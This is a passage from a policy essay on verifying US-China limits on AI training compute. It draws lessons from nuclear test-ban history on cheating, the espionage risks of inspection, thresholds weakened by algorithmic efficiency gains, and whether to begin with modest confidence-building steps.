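The harm from such cheating would vary greatly between the proposals. If China joined the incident channel and then concealed an accident, the United States would be little worse off than it is without a channel. If American companies obeyed a ban on training while a secret Chinese programme continued, China could take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026 but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger".

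Recent disputes have increased American distrust. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. Even if the charge is true, the companies broke no arms control agreement, because none covers this activity. Their conduct would therefore be weak evidence of how China would treat a formal promise, though it would give American officials good reason to insist on strong verification.

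MIRI's draft tries to meet the objection by not relying on trust. American inspectors would have to approve every large legal training run in China, and Chinese inspectors would do the same in the United States. Frontier training also needs thousands of expensive chips, which come from a few factories. These are good reasons to think a large secret programme would be difficult. But inspectors can approve only the runs they know about, and the draft depends on intelligence agencies and police to find the chips that companies and governments already own. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is therefore much stronger against a training ban than against the incident channel or an exchange of testing methods.

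In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire also doubts that Beijing would negotiate in good faith, but he still supports a narrow dialogue, which he wants Washington to combine with the strongest possible export controls until China changes its position. American policy in November was fairly close to this. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

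The pressure could also make an agreement less likely. China objects to measures that would stop it from catching up, and Chen says Chinese officials see America's wish to widen its lead as the main problem. They could take a limit on training as another attempt to keep China behind, especially if the United States had the better models when the limit took effect.

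## What carries over from test bans to AI limits, and what does not

The test-ban talks were held up for decades by the question of how much each government could learn about the other's activity and what it would have to reveal in return. A limit on training compute would raise the same question. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, examined it in August 2026 using a hypothetical US-China agreement. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let a joint technical body monitor it. Undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. Developers could still train models of any size, so the agreement would provide warning but not a cap. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful.

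Daley uses the history of arms control mainly to explain why verification is hard. The test-ban record is also relevant to questions that Daley mentions only briefly or not at all: what a limit leaves legal, how well a threshold holds up over time, and what a government has to promise its own sceptics.

### Secrets, spying and doubt

One of Daley's three warnings is that monitoring exposes secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when an agreement to stop would save both sides money. Fear of cheating explains only part of this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

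In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The other state will also notice once the weapons exist, so the chance that it finds out is:

λ + τ(1 − λ)

If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the chance of detecting cheating is 28 per cent. If inspections raise τ to 0.8, the chance rises to 82 per cent. An agreement holds if this chance, multiplied by what the cheat would lose if the agreement ended, is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. Inspections therefore make cheating less attractive, but if they reveal too many of a state's weaknesses, that state is safer without an agreement.

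Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several periods. Between the world wars, spies could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft needed inspectors because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused inspections partly to hide how weak its defences were, and Khrushchev later gave much the same reason in his memoirs. The Limited Test Ban resembles the naval treaties because each government could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments.

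Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. Missile silos are easy to see and have one purpose, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. AI training falls somewhere in between, because a large data centre is as visible as a silo but the chips inside may be doing commercial, scientific or military work. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, monitors might need to see chip inventories, network traffic and details of the run itself. They could then also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a company organises its most valuable work.

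Daley also warns that better analysis makes spying more effective. Satellites and automated tools could reduce the need for inspectors, but the same tools can extract more from whatever data the inspected country hands over. A series of brief reports on chip use might reveal when and how often a laboratory runs experiments and, combined with satellite images and hiring records, when its next model is due. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from stored data. Seismic stations posed less of a problem because they revealed little about a weapons programme beyond the time, place and approximate size of its explosions.

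According to Gallagher's history of test-ban verification, instruments can measure uncertainty, but politicians decide how much of it to accept. Daley expects opponents of a compute threshold to treat every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement, as test-ban opponents did with decoupling (muffling a nuclear blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity).

Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse. A country that fears spying shares less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents in the other country cite that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up the cycle because it improves both detection and espionage, while changes in training methods create new doubts about the threshold.

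The test-ban history gives this account mixed support. In the 1980s, Reagan's officials tightened the standard of accuracy and then insisted on measuring Soviet tests with cables beside the test shafts, which fits the cycle Daley describes. But the Soviet government accepted the cables, and in the early 1960s better seismology had helped persuade the United States to ask for fewer inspections.

Coe and Vaynman would put less weight on domestic politics than Daley does. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because the fear of exposure usually keeps monitoring too weak to satisfy the hawks. But in 1987 the White House refused 12 more seismic stations on Soviet soil. This counts against their argument, because the country that would have done the monitoring turned down the access.

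Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible. The inspected country could check what data the monitors had collected and kept. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles provides a precedent. Talks had stalled over an American demand for inspections "anytime anywhere", which American officials eventually decided they could not accept at their own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, negotiators then settled on a sensor at one Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Researchers have tested ways to limit disclosure in a few narrow AI verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody knows whether they would work against a determined state.

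### What a limit leaves legal

After 1963, the Soviet test programme moved underground, where testing was still legal. A cap on training compute would also leave other ways to improve AI. Daley mentions inference-time scaling, in which a trained model gains abilities by using more computation on each answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, do this routinely. The cap would not count the computation used to run them.

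Developers have already moved in this direction without a cap. *AI software progress*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, includes an estimate that reasoning models brought as large a gain on some benchmarks as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had focused on further training a smaller model.

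The Limited Test Ban changed the American programme little, because most of its tests were already underground. A training cap could likewise have little effect on a company that already gets much of its progress from other methods, though Daley does not make this comparison.

The comparison fails for the harm that a partial limit prevents. Underground testing removed most of the fallout, which had frightened the public. A model that becomes dangerous through longer reasoning is no safer than one that becomes dangerous through more training. A cap on training that leaves longer reasoning largely unrestricted might therefore calm the public, as the Limited Test Ban did, without reducing the harm as much.

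Longer reasoning has limits as a way around a cap on training. It uses chips every time someone asks a question, and inspectors could count those chips. It also starts from a trained model, so the cap would still affect what it could achieve. But nobody knows how much, and a treaty that covered only training would still allow developers to test how far longer reasoning can go.

### A threshold that ages

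The Threshold Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons meant the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974. Designers learned to get more information from smaller tests, but the explosion itself did not grow. A compute threshold is different because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years:

equivalent compute = actual compute × gᵗ

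MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves about threefold a year. MIRI's proposed ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the estimated rate, in three years a training run just under that limit could match one that uses about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, which is well above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

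More recent estimates are higher and very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. These rates lead to very different outcomes:

| Efficiency gain per year | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after one year | After three years | Time until 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ does now |
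|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
| 50 times | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 years |

The last column matters because MIRI's draft would not monitor runs below 10²² FLOP. Ho's best guess is that developers would need only two years to reproduce today's borderline models in runs they would not have to declare.

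The estimates vary so much because researchers have little data. They often have to guess how much compute a company used, and benchmarks go out of date quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions ranging from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, and called its own method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* subjectively weights the trends at different capability levels to reach its figure of 60. A treaty should not depend on any one of these estimates.

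A cap on the size of training runs might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. In one of its experiments, switching from an older design to a Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most progress works this way, it should slow down when runs stop growing. But these experiments used far less compute than frontier training, so the conclusions about larger models are extrapolations.

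Better data could keep efficiency rising under a cap. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Since MIRI's draft spares existing models, developers would still have capable ones to distil from.

MIRI's draft includes adjustable thresholds and research limits, and MIRI would also have inspectors restrict monitored runs to algorithms that existed before the agreement. It admits its starting figures are still a gamble. The political problem may be harder than the technical one. The 150-kiloton cap could survive without the review clause that Gromyko resisted, because the meaning of the limit stayed the same. But a compute limit weakens every year unless it is lowered, and under MIRI's draft either the United States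 or China could veto a change.

Compute has one advantage over yield, because a developer can calculate the compute for a training run before it starts, while seismologists could estimate the size of an explosion only after it had happened. MIRI prefers limiting compute to limiting capabilities directly for this reason, since nobody can be sure what a model can do until it has been trained.

### Trials before an agreement

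Daley sees the 20 years of work by the Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva as evidence that technical trials can come before political agreement, but thinks AI needs much shorter cycles. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would test what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly, and what secrets it leaks. Each country could begin with its own trials.

There is some reason to think the work could take less than two decades. Much of that time passed because governments refused to negotiate, and once Moscow admitted American scientists in 1986, they were soon recording near the Soviet test site. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification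 Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think the US government could introduce these methods in about a year, and that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements.

Seismologists had hundreds of nuclear explosions to practise on, but nobody has a comparable record of secret training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, relies on a single analysis for its claim that monitors can detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. It gives no lower limit and says little about deliberate concealment. To find out more, researchers would have to hide real computing facilities and see whether others could find them, much as Soviet scientists set off chemical explosions for American visitors to record.

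Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the two countries could check. It groups verification methods by whether they rely on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and recommends developing them in ways that both countries would trust. It also cautions that some methods are much less mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies.

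This is still far from a joint trial. In May, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems. In July, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The Geneva seismologists had a mandate from the governments that would later negotiate, which these efforts lack.

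A mandate alone would not prevent disputes. The Geneva experts of 1958 had one, but their agreement soon broke down over faulty American earthquake data that outsiders could not check. Daley suggests that people who test AI monitoring should disclose their funding, publish ranges of uncertainty and have their results independently replicated. Where details must stay secret, a panel that both sides trust would review them and release its conclusions. Such a panel might have caught the earthquake error years earlier.

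### What opponents get in return

Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising more underground tests, which a later ban would have to stop. Clinton offered the weapons laboratories money for work that could replace testing.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives two examples from other nuclear agreements. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept inspections at their own commercial plants. In New START, the American negotiators included an exchange of missile-test data because some senators wanted it, although the lead negotiator thought it unnecessary for verification.

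The difference between Kennedy's promise and Clinton's suggests how to judge concessions made for AI limits, though Baker does not list any. If a government won support for a training cap by exempting military models, or by subsidising larger data centres for inference, it would be following Kennedy. Public funding for safety research, or for medical models that need less compute, would be closer to what Clinton did. The country with the better models could also accept inspections first, much as the nuclear powers offered to open their own plants.

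Compensating AI companies for accepting limits would cost far more than compensation did for the test bans. The weapons laboratories and armed services depended on government money, so a president could offer them something they needed. AI companies can get money from investors and customers. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than three times the highest estimate of what the United States spent over three decades to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests.

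### How training differs from testing

Governments carried out nuclear tests, but private companies train frontier models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison on this difference, who worried that companies competing for the lead may undervalue national interests. A president could stop American nuclear tests with an order, but to stop a training run, a government needs a law or a contract that it can enforce against companies with a great deal to lose.

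AI companies sell the models they train. Nuclear tests brought in no revenue, so a ban saved money, and governments found few worthwhile uses even for peaceful explosions. AI models are already in wide commercial use, so a cap would deny people benefits as well as protect them from harm.

AI also changes faster. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, compute would grow about 70-fold in 32 months, the time the Comprehensive Test Ban took to go from the start of formal talks to the first signatures. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI companies can now alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

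Training leaves weaker evidence than a nuclear explosion. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and nobody could hide a site of that size for long. But observers can't tell what a data centre's chips are doing just by seeing the site. Smaller sites could also break a strict limit. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 1,000 would do it in a month. The smaller of these sites is a tenth of the size that *How to Catch a GPU* considers detectable. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore depend heavily on tracking chips from the factory onwards.

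Monitors would also have less time to respond. A single illegal nuclear test would have gained a country little, but one illegal training run could produce a finished model, which its developer could then copy. Daley points out that a system that detects the run only after that point provides information but no warning. The system would have to detect runs while they were under way, and the parties would need to agree beforehand on how to respond.

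Fujimoto and Benz see another problem with measurement. Under the treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, and experts on both sides could accept the results. There is not yet a test for whether a model will be harmful that everyone would accept. A compute limit avoids this problem by measuring compute instead of harm, so it will restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

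By the 1970s neither superpower expected nuclear tests to give it a decisive and permanent advantage, but some people expect AI to provide one. Daley's proposed exchange of warnings makes sense only if both countries think a small lead would soon disappear. A leader that expected its advantage to last would gain little by telling its rival what it was doing. A cap could appeal to the leader more, because it could preserve the lead. McNamara recommended the Limited Test Ban to the Senate partly on those grounds. But the other country has reason to refuse a limit that would preserve its rival's lead.

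AI training has no substitute like the computer simulations that replaced nuclear testing. The nuclear powers accepted zero yield partly because they could maintain their existing weapons without test explosions. Under a training cap, AI companies could likewise keep using their existing models, but they could not produce better ones by simulating a large training run. Companies use small runs to predict some results of larger ones, but this does not give them the larger model. MIRI also notes that these predictions mainly concern a statistical measure of error, which is hard to translate into practical abilities. A training cap would therefore require more of its members than the Comprehensive Test Ban required of the established nuclear powers.

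### Small steps or lost time

Baker gives the strongest historical argument for starting small. Each of the most effective verification systems in nuclear arms control followed a weaker one. Inspectors checked research reactors before all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. A first, incomplete system for AI would create legal powers and working habits that governments could extend when they had the political will. It would also let companies learn from experience whether inspections leaked their secrets.

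Others favour small steps because they see little chance of anything larger. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the US-China dialogue and incident channel have no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI. They are confidence-building measures, meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings, and Lonergan thinks people should judge them by that standard. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for arms control on AI and also suggest confidence-building measures.

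Baker's argument has a weakness, because it looks back from systems that succeeded and so leaves out weak arrangements that led nowhere. The Threshold Treaty had a verification protocol in 1974, but the network that now monitors nuclear tests grew mainly out of work done outside the treaties. Baker also reports that the early stages can be dangerous. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while international inspectors were visiting, with secret work going on in buildings next to those they inspected. Governments strengthened the system only after the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme. With AI, the failure that persuades governments to act might be irreversible.

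The main argument against small steps is that they take too long. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, calls time the commodity in shortest supply for keeping AI under control. If AI efficiency improves tenfold a year, a compute limit that arrives two years late has to be a hundred times lower to stop the same models. Governments can also use small steps as an excuse to put off larger ones, as the Reagan and Bush administrations did with the Threshold Treaty and the Peaceful Explosions Treaty.

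But a small step wastes time only if governments could have used that time for something better. In July 1963 they could not have agreed on a full ban, and holding out for one would have meant more fallout. In December 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed a cap on training, so the incident channel is not replacing one. The Center for American Progress itself wants the two countries to use their talks to gain time. Larger steps also do not always have to wait for small ones to build trust. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

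The two sides of this argument may be closer than they seem, because much depends on the terms of a small step. Baker thinks the early nuclear inspections failed in Iraq partly because their rules were hard to change, and every country had to ratify the improvements separately. The Threshold Treaty delayed the exchange of calibration data until ratification, which took 16 years. A US-China agreement to declare large training runs could avoid both mistakes if it let officials revise the threshold without a new treaty and if the two governments began exchanging data immediately.
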